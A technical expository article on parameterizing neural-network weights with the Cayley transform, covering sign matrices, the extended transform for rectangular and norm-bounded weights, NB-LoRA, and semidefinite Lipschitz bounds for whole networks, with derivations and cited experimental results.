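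An optimizer can use the same idea, called pivoting, during training. When A becomes large, the program computes a new D for the current weights and continues with the smaller A that goes with it. This changes neither the weights nor the network's output, but any running averages that Adam has stored refer to the old A. Pivoting deals only with half-turns. It doesn't change the determinant of the weights, so training still cannot move between determinants 1 and −1. The paper reports no training experiments.

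Li and Shen (2026) use a fixed matrix of this kind in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. To merge two separately trained networks, they rotate the internal coordinates of each so that the two match, then average the weights. An initial matching step may give an orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, so they choose a signed factor at the start to match the determinant, keep it fixed, and train only the Cayley part.

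### Why gradient descent cannot train D

Gradient descent changes parameters by small amounts, but each diagonal entry of D must be either 1 or −1. Values in between would break orthogonality, since a column multiplied by 0.5 would have length 0.5 instead of 1. Helfrich and colleagues therefore fix D before training and tune the number of −1s as a hyperparameter for each task.

Maduranga, Helfrich and Ye (2018), in *Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform*, remove this setting by using complex numbers. Their A equals minus its conjugate transpose, and the diagonal entries of D have the form e^(iθ), with a separate angle θ for each column. An angle of 0 gives 1, an angle of π gives −1, and the angles in between give other points on the unit circle, so the weight matrix W stays unitary as the angles change. The angle for column k affects only that column, and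 the column's derivative with respect to the angle is i times the column, so backpropagation can train the angles along with A.

In their experiments, Maduranga and colleagues got results with the complex version that were comparable to or better than those of the real version, without tuning the number of −1s. The complex version requires complex arithmetic, but it reaches every unitary matrix, including the real ones with determinant −1. Those come from a real A with an odd number of angles equal to π and the rest 0. Moving one angle gradually from 0 to π leads smoothly from a matrix with determinant 1 to one with determinant −1, through complex matrices.

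### Whether the gap matters

Helfrich and colleagues found that the best D for recurrent networks depended on the task. They tested several tasks, including classifying handwritten MNIST digits one pixel at a time, in either the normal order or a fixed scrambled order.

| Task | Best number of −1s among n |
|---|---|
| Digits, pixels in order | n/10 |
| Predicting speech | n/10 |
| Digits, pixels scrambled | n/2 |
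| Copying a sequence after a long delay | n/2 |
| Adding two marked numbers, sequence length 200 | n/2 |
| Adding two marked numbers, sequence length 400 or 750 | 7n/10 |

They suspect that more −1s help with the long-term dependencies that scrambling the pixels creates. They don't report how much accuracy the other settings lost, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The network's expressiveness hardly explains these differences. For a fixed D, the transform reaches all but a thin set of the orthogonal matrices with the same determinant as D, and it comes arbitrarily close to those it misses. With 170 units, n/10 is 17 and n/2 is 85. Both are odd, so D has determinant −1 in both settings, and they cover almost exactly the same matrices.

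The starting point is a likelier explanation. With Helfrich and colleagues' initialization, n/2 spreads the eigenvalues around the whole unit circle, while n/10 leaves most of them in the right half. Training may not move them far, because the learning rate for A on the digit tasks was 0.0001 or 0.00001. The optimizer, RMSprop, scales its steps much as Adam does, so each step changes an entry of A by roughly the learning rate. Changing an entry by 1 would take roughly 10,000 to 100,000 steps, even if they all went in the same direction.

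For convolutional image classifiers, Trockman and Kolter found no improvement from adding random sign matrices. One difference in a recurrent network is that it feeds the output of its matrix back into the same matrix, after an activation. A component with an eigenvalue near 1 changes slowly from step to step, while one with an eigenvalue near −1 reverses almost completely. Renumbering the units does not change the eigenvalues. In a feed-forward network, each matrix acts once, and the next layer can undo a change in the order or sign of the matrix's outputs.

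With the MaxMin activation, the sign of the weight matrix's determinant makes no difference. MaxMin sorts each pair of numbers, so swapping the two numbers first doesn't change its output. Swapping the two corresponding rows of the weight matrix, and their biases, therefore leaves the layer's function unchanged but reverses the sign of the determinant. With ReLU, swapping two rows also requires swapping the matching columns of the next matrix, which reverses the sign of that matrix's determinant too. Repeating this through the network moves any unwanted sign to the last layer, which is usually rectangular and so has no determinant.

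Half-turns also seem to matter little, at least when training starts far from them. Li and Shen compared the Cayley transform with the matrix exponential, which can produce half-turns, for the main rotation in their merging method. They measured how far the error rises along the straight line between the two networks' weights, so lower is better. The Cayley transform scored 0.82 on an image model and 0.18 on a small language model, while the exponential scored 0.84 and 0.23. By default their transforms start at the identity, so the comparison doesn't test a task that needs a half-turn.

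Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, call the restriction to determinant 1 a "minor caveat" that does not hurt performance, citing three earlier papers rather than a test of their own. Their method, POET, trains language models by rotating fixed random weight matrices. It regularly merges the learned rotation into the weights and resets A to zero, so each transform stays near the identity, but the product of many transforms can still be a half-turn. The product still has determinant 1, but this does not limit which weights the method can reach when the weight matrix is rectangular. For example, the outputs of a tall matrix do not span every direction, and reflecting an unused direction before the rotation reverses the determinant without changing the weights.

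## Rectangular weights and weights with a chosen norm bound

The Cayley transform takes a square matrix, but most layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs. The simplest remedy is to pad the free matrix with zeros to make it square. For a layer with 2 inputs and 5 outputs, adding three columns of zeros to a free 5×2 matrix gives a 5×5 matrix, and the transform is applied to it as before. The output is orthogonal, so its first two columns form a 5×2 semi-orthogonal matrix.

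Trockman and Kolter start from this construction but use the zeros to shorten the computation. Without this shortcut, a program would have to invert a 1,000×1,000 matrix for a 1,000×10 weight matrix and then discard 990 columns of the result.

### The extended Cayley transform

Split the free tall matrix into a square block X at the top and a block Y with the remaining rows. After padding, subtracting the transpose gives the skew-symmetric matrix

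K = [[X − Xᵀ, −Yᵀ], [Y, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row of blocks. The transform is (I − K)(I + K)⁻¹, and only the first columns of the inverse matter. Let P be the top part of those columns and R the bottom part. Since I + K times its inverse is the identity,

(I + X − Xᵀ)P − YᵀR = I and YP + R = 0.

The second equation gives R = −YP. Substituting this into the first gives (I + Z)P = I, where

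Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY.

So P = (I + Z)⁻¹. Multiplying these columns by I − K gives the two blocks of the result:

- top: (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z)
- bottom: −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹

This is the extended Cayley transform. The matrix it inverts has only as many rows as the weight matrix has columns, so it is 10×10 in the example above. If Y has no rows, Z is skew-symmetric and the formula reduces to the ordinary transform. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the minus sign in the bottom block, which makes no important difference because Y and −Y give the same Z.

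Both properties of the transform follow from one identity. The skew-symmetric parts of Z and Zᵀ cancel, so

Z + Zᵀ = 2YᵀY.

For any vector x, this gives 2xᵀZx = xᵀ(Z + Zᵀ)x = 2‖Yx‖², and therefore

‖(I + Z)x‖² = ‖x‖² + 2‖Yx‖² + ‖Zx‖².

I + Z never shortens a vector, so it always has an inverse. To check that the columns of the result Q are orthonormal, write

QᵀQ = ((I + Z)⁻¹)ᵀ [(I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY] (I + Z)⁻¹.

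The product (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) expands to I − (Z + Zᵀ) + ZᵀZ, and 4YᵀY equals 2(Z + Zᵀ). The bracket therefore equals I + (Z + Zᵀ) + ZᵀZ, which is (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z). The outer factors cancel it, leaving QᵀQ = I.

The smallest example has one column and two rows. With X = 0 and Y = 0.5, Z = 0.25. The top entry is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 and the bottom entry is −2 × 0.5/1.25 = −0.8. The column (0.6, −0.8) has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

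As a layer with one input, the column (0.6, −0.8) maps 5 to (3, −4), which also has length 5. All tall semi-orthogonal matrices preserve length in this way. For a wide layer, a program applies the transform to the transposed shape and transposes the result. Wide semi-orthogonal matrices do not preserve every length. For example, the row (0.6, −0.8) maps the vector (0.6, −0.8) to 1 but maps (0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1, to 0.

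### What the extended transform misses

*Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) proves that the extended transform can produce a semi-orthogonal matrix with top block G if and only if I + G is invertible. In the example, the only column it cannot produce is (−1, 0), which the output approaches as Y grows.

Replacing the zero block in K with other numbers would not close this gap. If G maps a vector v of length 1 to −v, the top block already accounts for the full length of the output, so the bottom block must map v to zero. Any square orthogonal matrix that begins with these columns then has an eigenvalue of −1, and the Cayley transform cannot produce such a matrix.

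Z is linear in X but quadratic in Y, so the two also affect the result differently. In the two-row example, the bottom entry is −0.8 at Y = 0.5, −1 at Y = 1 and about −0.2 at Y = 10. When Y has many rows, even small entries can make YᵀY large. If Y has 1,000 rows and a few columns of random entries with a typical size of 0.1, YᵀY is about 10 times the identity. Unless X is large, the top block then starts near −0.8 times the identity, close to the matrices that the transform cannot reach. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) handles these different effects by dividing X and Y by their own sizes and training a separate scale for each.

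### Weights that may shrink their input

All the matrices so far have singular values of 1, so a square layer cannot discard useless features of its input, as Tsuzuku and colleagues objected. With one input and one output, the weight has to be 1 or −1, although multiplying by any number in between is also 1-Lipschitz. Orthogonality is stricter than necessary if the goal is only to limit how much a layer stretches its input. The looser condition ‖W‖ ≤ 1 allows each singular value to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, but gradients can then shrink as they pass back through the layer.

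Wang and Manchester construct these matrices with the same transform. From here on, A and B are the two parts of its output, not the skew-symmetric matrix and free matrix of earlier sections. For a layer with p inputs and q outputs, X is q×q and Y is p×q. The top block of the output is Aᵀ and the bottom block is Bᵀ. Because the columns are orthonormal,

AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

The weight matrix is W = 2AᵀB.

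To see that its norm is at most 1, place A and B side by side. The equation above means that the wide matrix [A B] has orthonormal rows, so it never lengthens a vector. Take any u and v of length 1 and stack them into one vector, whose length is √2. Then ‖Au + Bv‖² ≤ 2, and

4(Au)ᵀ(Bv) = ‖Au + Bv‖² − ‖Au − Bv‖² ≤ 2.

Halving this gives uᵀWv = 2(Au)ᵀ(Bv) ≤ 1. The spectral norm of W is the largest value of uᵀWv, so ‖W‖ ≤ 1. In the example, A = 0.6 and B = −0.8, so W = 2 × 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.96.

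### Why this family has no gaps

The formula produces every matrix with norm at most 1. Wang and Manchester prove this by working backwards from W. Its singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, consists of two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal matrix of singular values. For each singular value σ, they find numbers a and b with a² + b² = 1 and 2ab = σ. Adding and subtracting these equations gives (a + b)² = 1 + σ and (a − b)² = 1 − σ, so

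a = (√(1 + σ) + √(1 − σ))/2 and b = (√(1 + σ) − √(1 − σ))/2.

For σ = 0.96, the two roots are 1.4 and 0.2, so a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. If Σₐ and Σ_b are diagonal matrices holding the values of a and b, then A = Σₐ Uᵀ and B = Σ_b Vᵀ give the required W for square matrices. Other shapes only require adding rows or columns of zeros.

The extended transform may not be able to produce this pair. But multiplying both A and B from the left by the same orthogonal matrix S₀ leaves W unchanged, because S₀ᵀS₀ = I, and there is always a diagonal S₀ of 1s and −1s that gives a pair the transform can produce. This follows from Kahan's averaging argument for sign matrices, which works for any square matrix, and Wang and colleagues give another proof that chooses the signs one at a time. In the smallest case, the transform cannot produce the column (−1, 0), but it can produce (1, 0), and both give W = 0.

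Orthogonal weights are also much easier to reach this way. Setting A = I/√2 and B = R/√2 gives W = R for any orthogonal matrix R, including the reflections and half-turns that the ordinary Cayley transform cannot produce. The corresponding free matrices are X = 0 and Y = −0.414Rᵀ, so none of their entries exceeds 0.414 in absolute value. Training can also move from a rotation to a reflection, because W can pass through matrices that shrink some directions.

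This flexibility doubles the number of parameters for a square n×n weight, since X and Y together contain 2n² numbers and W contains n². The map from Y to W also reverses direction at the norm limit. In the one-number example, W falls from 0 at Y = 0 to −1 at Y ≈ 0.414, then rises back to 0 at Y = 1. At the turning point, the gradient with respect to Y is zero whatever the error is. This is harmless if the error would be lowest at a W below −1, since −1 is then the best value allowed. If the error is lowest at a W above −1, the turning point is a local maximum of the error, and a small disturbance is enough to move training away from it.

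Scaling gives any other bound L. The matrices L·2AᵀB are exactly those with spectral norm at most L, and L times a semi-orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to L. To give a whole network the Lipschitz bound γ, Wang and Manchester multiply by √γ at the input and again at the output, and keep every layer in between 1-Lipschitz. Those layers are sandwich layers, which put the activation between A and B. If the optimizer also trains L, the formula still gives a valid bound, but its value is not known in advance.

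### NB-LoRA: bounding a fine-tuning update

The same construction can limit how far fine-tuning changes a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to adapt a large pretrained model to a new task, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable update W = (α/r)BᵀA, where A and B have only r rows each and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix and r = 16, A and B together have 131,072 entries, while W₀ has nearly 17 million. LoRA limits the rank of the update but not its norm.

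Wang and colleagues limit both with NB-LoRA (norm-bounded LoRA). It writes the update as

W = 2BᵀSA,

where S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers s₁, ..., s_r. The extended Cayley transform produces A and B together from two free matrices of the same sizes, so AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I again. The transform inverts only an r×r matrix.

The largest singular value of W is at most the largest entry of S, the second largest is at most the second largest entry, and so on. The proof uses Bhatia and Kittaneh's 1990 matrix version of the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². Applied to S^½A and S^½B, it bounds the singular values of W by those of S^½(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)S^½, which equals S. Conversely, NB-LoRA can produce every update within these limits. The proof of this converse is the same as before, with each singular value divided by its own limit.

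A user can therefore bound any norm that depends only on the singular values. Besides the spectral norm, these include the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a spectral bound δ, every entry of S equals δ. For the other two, the program trains r extra numbers t and sets

s = δ·[softmax(t/√r)]^(1/p),

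with p = 1 for the nuclear norm and p = 2 for the Frobenius norm. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the p-th powers of s add up to δᵖ. With r = 4 and a nuclear bound of 4, for example, the limits could start at (1, 1, 1, 1) and move to (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), allowing one direction to grow at the expense of the others.

NB-LoRA bounds only the update W. The spectral norm of the adapted matrix can be as large as ‖W₀‖ + ‖W‖, and NB-LoRA does not limit ‖W₀‖, so it does not make a language model provably robust.

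### Why the learning rate may matter less

LoRA usually starts with B = 0 and small random numbers in A, so that the update is zero at first. Each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so the gradient starts at zero for A and small for B, which makes early training slow. A higher learning rate speeds it up but may make training unstable later, when A and B have grown.

NB-LoRA also starts with B = 0, but then AAᵀ = I, so A cannot be small. Throughout training,

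(SA)(SA)ᵀ + (SB)(SB)ᵀ = S².

SA and SB multiply the error signal in the gradients for B and A, respectively. They cannot both be small, and neither can have a larger Frobenius norm than S. If the layer's inputs and error signals stay bounded, so do the gradients. Wang and colleagues call this argument informal. It covers the gradients for A and B, but the optimizer updates the free matrices that determine A and B.

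They tested NB-LoRA mainly on language models released in 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or programming data, then measured performance on two standard test sets for each subject, including GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. Besides LoRA, they compared NB-LoRA with DoRA, which trains the direction and length of each weight column separately, and PiSSA, which starts A and B from the largest singular values of W₀. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved at different learning rates. NB-LoRA used a nuclear-norm bound. A dash means no reported result.

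| Model | Method | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | LoRA | 86.2 | 86.2 | failed | – |
| | PiSSA | 83.6 | 79.0 | 41.8 | – |
| | NB-LoRA | 87.1 | 85.4 | 83.3 | – |
| Llama 2 7B, r = 128 | LoRA | – | 52.8 | 58.3 | failed |
| | NB-LoRA | – | 57.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, r = 16 | LoRA | – | 43.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| | NB-LoRA | – | 49.4 | 56.8 | 55.6 |

NB-LoRA clearly worked over a wider range of learning rates. PiSSA also starts with large gradients but has no norm bound. On the 70-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell by half as the learning rate rose, while NB-LoRA's fell by less than 4 points, so large early gradients alone do not explain NB-LoRA's stability. In a longer run on the smaller model, Wang and colleagues also attributed PiSSA's poor results to the growing norm of its updates.

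The gain in the best accuracy is much smaller. At r = 16, LoRA's 57.5 is the highest score in its group. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on three other models, at three learning rates each. With the best rate for each method, the average over mathematics and programming was 52.3 for NB-LoRA, 51.6 for LoRA, 51.5 for DoRA and 51.2 for PiSSA. In mathematics, LoRA's best result was slightly higher than NB-LoRA's on two of the three models.

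Later work makes this distinction more important. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluates ten LoRA methods with a thorough search over learning rates and concludes that plain LoRA often matches or beats its variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant with initial gradients about 100 times larger than LoRA's scored 64.1 on GSM8K at a learning rate of 0.000001, against 52.8 for LoRA. At high enough learning rates, however, LoRA's best score exceeded those of most variants. Both results fit the table. LoRA's small early gradients are a problem at low learning rates, but tuning the rate largely solves it. NB-LoRA's main practical advantage is that it needs less tuning.

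On the 70-billion-parameter model, NB-LoRA took about 9% longer than LoRA and used about 5% more memory. With r = 128 on Llama 2 7B, training with NB-LoRA took 20 minutes, compared with 17.5 for PiSSA and 24 for DoRA, which has to compute the full update matrix.

### How tight the bound is, and what it protects

*Decoupling Angles and Strength in Low-rank Adaptation* (Bini, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) proposes another bounded method, DeLoRA, which builds the update from r rank-one pieces, each with an equal share of the allowed Frobenius norm. The total can reach the bound only if all the pieces are the same. DeLoRA also has to subtract its starting value so that the update begins at zero, which uses half of the allowed norm. When Wang and colleagues set the bound to 10, DeLoRA's updates reached a norm of only about 2.5. NB-LoRA's updates came close to the bound, and its accuracy was about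 10% higher under the same bound.

A bound on the update may also reduce forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. For an old input x, the update W changes the layer's output by Wx. To a first approximation, the error on that input changes by at most the product of ‖W‖, the length of x and the length of the error's gradient with respect to that output. Bounding ‖W‖ doesn't require the old training data, which is often unavailable.

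Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a vision transformer that classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories with about 80% accuracy. They fine-tuned it to read house numbers in street photographs. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA learned the new task well, but their ImageNet accuracy fell below 10%. The drop came before they had finished learning the new task, so stopping early would not have prevented it. When the nuclear norm of the NB-LoRA update was limited to a tenth of that of W₀, the model kept high accuracy on ImageNet and learned the new task about as well. Several other methods produced updates with norms more than ten times larger. VeRA, which learns scaling vectors, also balanced the two tasks well without an explicit bound, but NB-LoRA did better on both. Experiments with two other image data sets gave similar results.

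### Relaxed Cayley weights

In *Cayley-Reparameterized Graph Convolutional Networks for Active Learning*, Sahbi (2026) has a simpler way to let the singular values vary. The networks recognize actions from the positions of people's joints. They must be invertible because Sahbi's method designs new examples in the network's internal space and maps them back to joint positions for a person to label.

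The ordinary Cayley transform does not depend on the diagonal of its free matrix, because subtracting the transpose cancels it. Sahbi uses the diagonal entries b₁, ..., bₙ as scales. The weight matrix is an orthogonal matrix from the Cayley transform, multiplied on the left by a diagonal matrix with entries exp(bᵢ) + λ, where λ is a positive constant. These entries are the singular values of the weight matrix. Unlike 2AᵀB, this product does not cover every matrix, because its rows are always perpendicular.

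The guarantee is also of a different kind. Let K be the Lipschitz bound of the network and M that of its inverse. Sahbi's result limits the product KM to the product, over the layers, of

(s_max + λ)/(s_min + λ) · (u/l),

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest values of exp(bᵢ) in the layer, and u and l are the largest and smallest slopes of the activation. The slopes were 0.99 and 0.95, so the activation adds only about 4% per layer. This limits how unevenly the network stretches different directions, but not how much it stretches them. If every singular value were 10, the first fraction would be 1, although each weight matrix would lengthen vectors tenfold. Training can also raise s_max without limit, so the value of the guarantee is known only afterwards. A certificate based on the classification margin would need a separate bound on K.

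In Sahbi's tests with 15% of the training data labelled, relaxing the weights improved accuracy considerably at one setting.

| Weights | Two-person actions | Hand actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.7% | 16.8% |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 52.3% | 16.8% |
| Relaxed, λ = 0.01 | 53.8% | 26.1% |
| Relaxed, λ = 0.1 | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| Relaxed, λ = 1 | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| Relaxed, λ = 2 | 67.7% | 42.5% |

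The results depend heavily on λ and do not change smoothly with it. All the reported accuracies for two-person actions with limited labels are consistent with a test set of only 65 sequences, so the gap between 52.3% and 80.0% would be 18 sequences. On hand actions, using a penalty on uneven stretching instead of the Cayley transform gave 42.5% accuracy, the same as the relaxed weights with λ = 2.

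## Bounding the whole network instead of each layer

The constructions so far bound one weight matrix at a time, and the network's Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' bounds. This product can be much larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| if its first-layer weights are 1 and −1 and its second-layer weights are both 1. This function is 1-Lipschitz, but each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

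Limiting every layer's norm to 1 would halve the output to |x|/2, as in the earlier ReLU example, and adding layers would not help. A bound on the whole network can allow the original weights.

### Why the product is too large

The product of the norms is exact only if the most-stretched directions of successive matrices line up and the activations between them pass changes on at full slope. In the example, the first matrix sends every change along (1, −1), while the second stretches (1, 1) most and maps (1, −1) to zero. If both ReLUs had slope 1, the output would not change. It changes only because one ReLU has slope 0, which stops the two components from cancelling.

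*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) estimates the effect for matrices that stretch one direction much more than the others. If these directions are random, the output direction of one matrix is nearly perpendicular to the direction that the next one stretches most. The activation can bring them closer by giving slope 0 to the entries whose signs disagree. In the worst case, only about 1/π of the stretch remains after each activation. Five matrices have four activations between them, so the product of norms would be about π⁴ ≈ 100 times too large. This is only a rough guide because trained weights are not random.

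### A bound from the slopes of the activations

Finding the smallest Lipschitz bound is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, compute a good upper bound instead. The only property of the activation σ they use is that its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1, which is true of ReLU and tanh.

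Take a network with one hidden layer, W₁σ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, and compare two inputs that differ by Δx. The values entering the activation differ by Δv = W₀Δx, the values leaving it differ by some Δz, and the outputs differ by Δy = W₁Δz. The slope condition puts each Δzᵢ between 0 and Δvᵢ, so Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0. This remains true after multiplication by any positive number λᵢ, called a multiplier. Now suppose that

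γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ ≥ 2 Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

for every Δx and Δz. The right side is never negative for the actual network, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖, and γ is a Lipschitz bound.

Both sides are quadratic, so a matrix can express the condition. A symmetric matrix H is positive semidefinite, written H ⪰ 0, if vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The condition holds if

H = [[γI, −W₀ᵀΛ, 0], [−ΛW₀, 2Λ, −W₁ᵀ], [0, −W₁, γI]] ⪰ 0.

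We can check this by stacking Δx, Δz and Δy/γ into one vector v. Then vᵀHv is the left side of the condition minus the right side. A deeper network adds one diagonal block 2Λₖ for each hidden layer, with −ΛₖWₖ connecting it to the previous layer. All other blocks are zero.

For the network that computes |x|, set γ and both multipliers to 1. With v = (p, q₁, q₂, r), the expression vᵀHv becomes

(p − q₁ + q₂)² + (r − q₁ − q₂)²,

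which is never negative. The inequality therefore certifies the exact bound of 1, half the product of the norms.

The bound is not always exact. If the outgoing weights are 1 and −1 instead, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the smallest γ that the inequality allows is 2. The inequality does not depend on the biases, so γ must also hold for a network with the same weights and a bias of 1 in each hidden unit, which has a slope of 2 between x = −1 and x = 1.

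For fixed weights, H is linear in γ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest γ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with standard solvers. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the many zero blocks to split the large constraint into equivalent smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. Semidefinite programming methods still scale much worse than multiplying norms, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

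The original paper also claimed a tighter version, in which extra multipliers link pairs of units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with a small network that approximates a cosine. The network's steepest slope is about 1, but the linked version certified bounds arbitrarily close to zero. The mistake was to assume that two units with the same activation always respond alike. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises more, but only the second output changes. The multipliers must therefore form a diagonal matrix, with one for each unit.

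### Enforcing the inequality during training

Certifying a finished network is easier than training one to meet a chosen bound. During training, both the weights and the multipliers change, and H contains their products, so the constraint is no longer convex in the two together. In 2020, Pauli and colleagues fixed the multipliers and alternated between ordinary training and a semidefinite program that adjusted a copy of the weights. On MNIST digits, a network with 50 hidden units reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training, and its certified Lipschitz bound was 8.7 instead of 96.6. But training took 2,566 seconds instead of 56. The solver treats every weight as a variable, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of weights.

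A barrier avoids the solver by adding a multiple of −log det H to the training error. This term grows without limit as H approaches the edge of the permitted set. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on a small problem with two inputs. Training with the barrier took 1.15 to 1.3 times as long as unconstrained training, projection after every step took 7.4 times as long, and the alternating method took 79 times as long. On MNIST, with hidden layers of 100 and 30 units, the barrier took 1.74 times as long as unconstrained training.

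These timings show that a barrier can be fast on small networks, but training has to start from weights that already satisfy the inequality, and every step must be short enough to stay inside the permitted set. Each step also requires a matrix factorization for every layer, with computation time that grows with the cube of the width. Wang and Manchester describe barriers and projections as a major bottleneck at about 1,000 units. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) still alternates with a solver, and notes that large networks may need further approximation.

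A direct parameterization also needs matrix inverses, but it removes the other two difficulties because every setting of the free parameters is valid. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) introduced one for networks whose hidden units satisfy an equation involving all of them, and in which any hidden unit may connect to any other. A feedforward network connects only neighbouring layers, so its parameterization must also make the weights of all other connections zero.

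### Deriving the weights

Wang and Manchester use the fact that PPᵀ is always positive semidefinite, because vᵀPPᵀv = ‖Pᵀv‖² ≥ 0. They look for a P that gives H = PPᵀ the right pattern, then read the weights from H.

Number the weight matrices W₀ to W_L. H needs nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. To get this, let P have blocks D₋₁, D₀, ..., D_L on its diagonal and −V₀, ..., −V_L directly below. Multiplying out gives

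- on the diagonal: VₖVₖᵀ + DₖDₖᵀ
- below the diagonal: −VₖDₖ₋₁ᵀ

Blocks farther from the diagonal are zero. But each diagonal block for a hidden layer must equal 2Λₖ, a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and arbitrary Vₖ and Dₖ would not produce one.

The extended Cayley transform solves this problem. For each layer it turns free matrices Xₖ and Yₖ into Aₖ and Bₖ with AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I. Let Ψₖ be a diagonal matrix whose entries are exponentials of free numbers, so that they are always positive, and set

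Dₖ = √2·ΨₖAₖ and Vₖ = √2·ΨₖBₖ.

The diagonal block is then 2Ψₖ(AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ)Ψₖ = 2Ψₖ². It is diagonal, as required, and the multipliers are Λₖ = Ψₖ².

The block below the diagonal is −2ΨₖBₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁. In H this block is −ΛₖWₖ, so multiplying by −Λₖ⁻¹ gives the weights:

Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁.

The first and last diagonal blocks must equal γI. The same formula gives this with A₋₁ = I, Ψ₋₁ = √(γ/2)·I and Ψ_L = √(2/γ)·I. These end values match Λₖ = Ψₖ² from the paper's appendix, but not Λₖ = ½Ψₖ² from its main text. The main text also leaves out the factors of √2 in Dₖ and Vₖ.

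The weights of neighbouring layers are no longer independent, because Bₖ appears in Wₖ, Aₖ appears in Wₖ₊₁, and the combined size of Aₖ and Bₖ is fixed. If every Ψ is the identity, a matrix between two hidden layers can have norm up to 2. To reach 2, Bₖ must be as large as possible for some combination of hidden units, and the next matrix then maps that combination to zero. In the network for |x|, the first layer's B is as large as possible for the combination (1, −1), which the second layer maps to zero.

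### A network with one number per layer

The formula is easiest to check when every matrix is a single number. Take one hidden unit and γ = 1, with A₀ = B₀ = 1/√2, B₁ = 1 and Ψ₀ = 1/2. The first weight is

W₀ = 2 × 2 × (1/√2) × (1/√2) = 2,

where the second factor is Ψ₀⁻¹ and the last is Ψ₋₁. The second weight is

W₁ = 2 × (1/√2) × 1 × (1/√2) × (1/2) = 1/2,

where the second factor is Ψ₁⁻¹.

The first layer doubles changes in its input, but the network still has a Lipschitz bound of 1. The multiplier is λ = Ψ₀² = 1/4, the only value that gives this bound. For these two weights, the matrix inequality holds only if γ ≥ 2λ + 1/(8λ), and the right side is smallest at λ = 1/4, where it equals 1. Fixing λ at 1 would loosen the best bound to 2.125.

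A scalar network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 cannot have a norm product above 1. Its two weights cannot be misaligned, so the magnitude of its slope equals the norm product wherever the ReLU is active. The network for |x| needs two hidden units to reach a product of 2. Wang and Manchester measured a product of about 65.9 at a bound of 1 in a larger trained network, described below.

### Which networks the formula reaches

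Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies the matrix inequality for a bound γ if and only if the formula can produce its weights. The derivation shows one direction. For the other, they start with weights and multipliers that satisfy the inequality and recover the parameters layer by layer:

1. Set Ψₖ to the square root of Λₖ.
2. Solve the weight formula for Bₖ, using the Aₖ₋₁ from the previous layer.
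3. Choose Aₖ so that AₖAₖᵀ = I − BₖBₖᵀ.

The last step is possible only if I − BₖBₖᵀ is positive semidefinite, which follows from H ⪰ 0. The Cayley transform cannot produce an Aₖ with an eigenvalue of −1, but multiplying Aₖ on the right by a suitable orthogonal matrix removes that eigenvalue without changing AₖAₖᵀ. A corresponding change to the next layer's B compensates for the multiplication.

The parameterization therefore covers all weights that satisfy the matrix inequality, so it excludes none that a barrier or projection method would allow. It does not cover all γ-Lipschitz networks. For example, at γ = 1 it cannot produce the weights of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. On any bounded range of inputs, though, a single ReLU unit with a large enough bias c computes the same function, because ReLU(x + c) − c = x whenever x ≥ −c.

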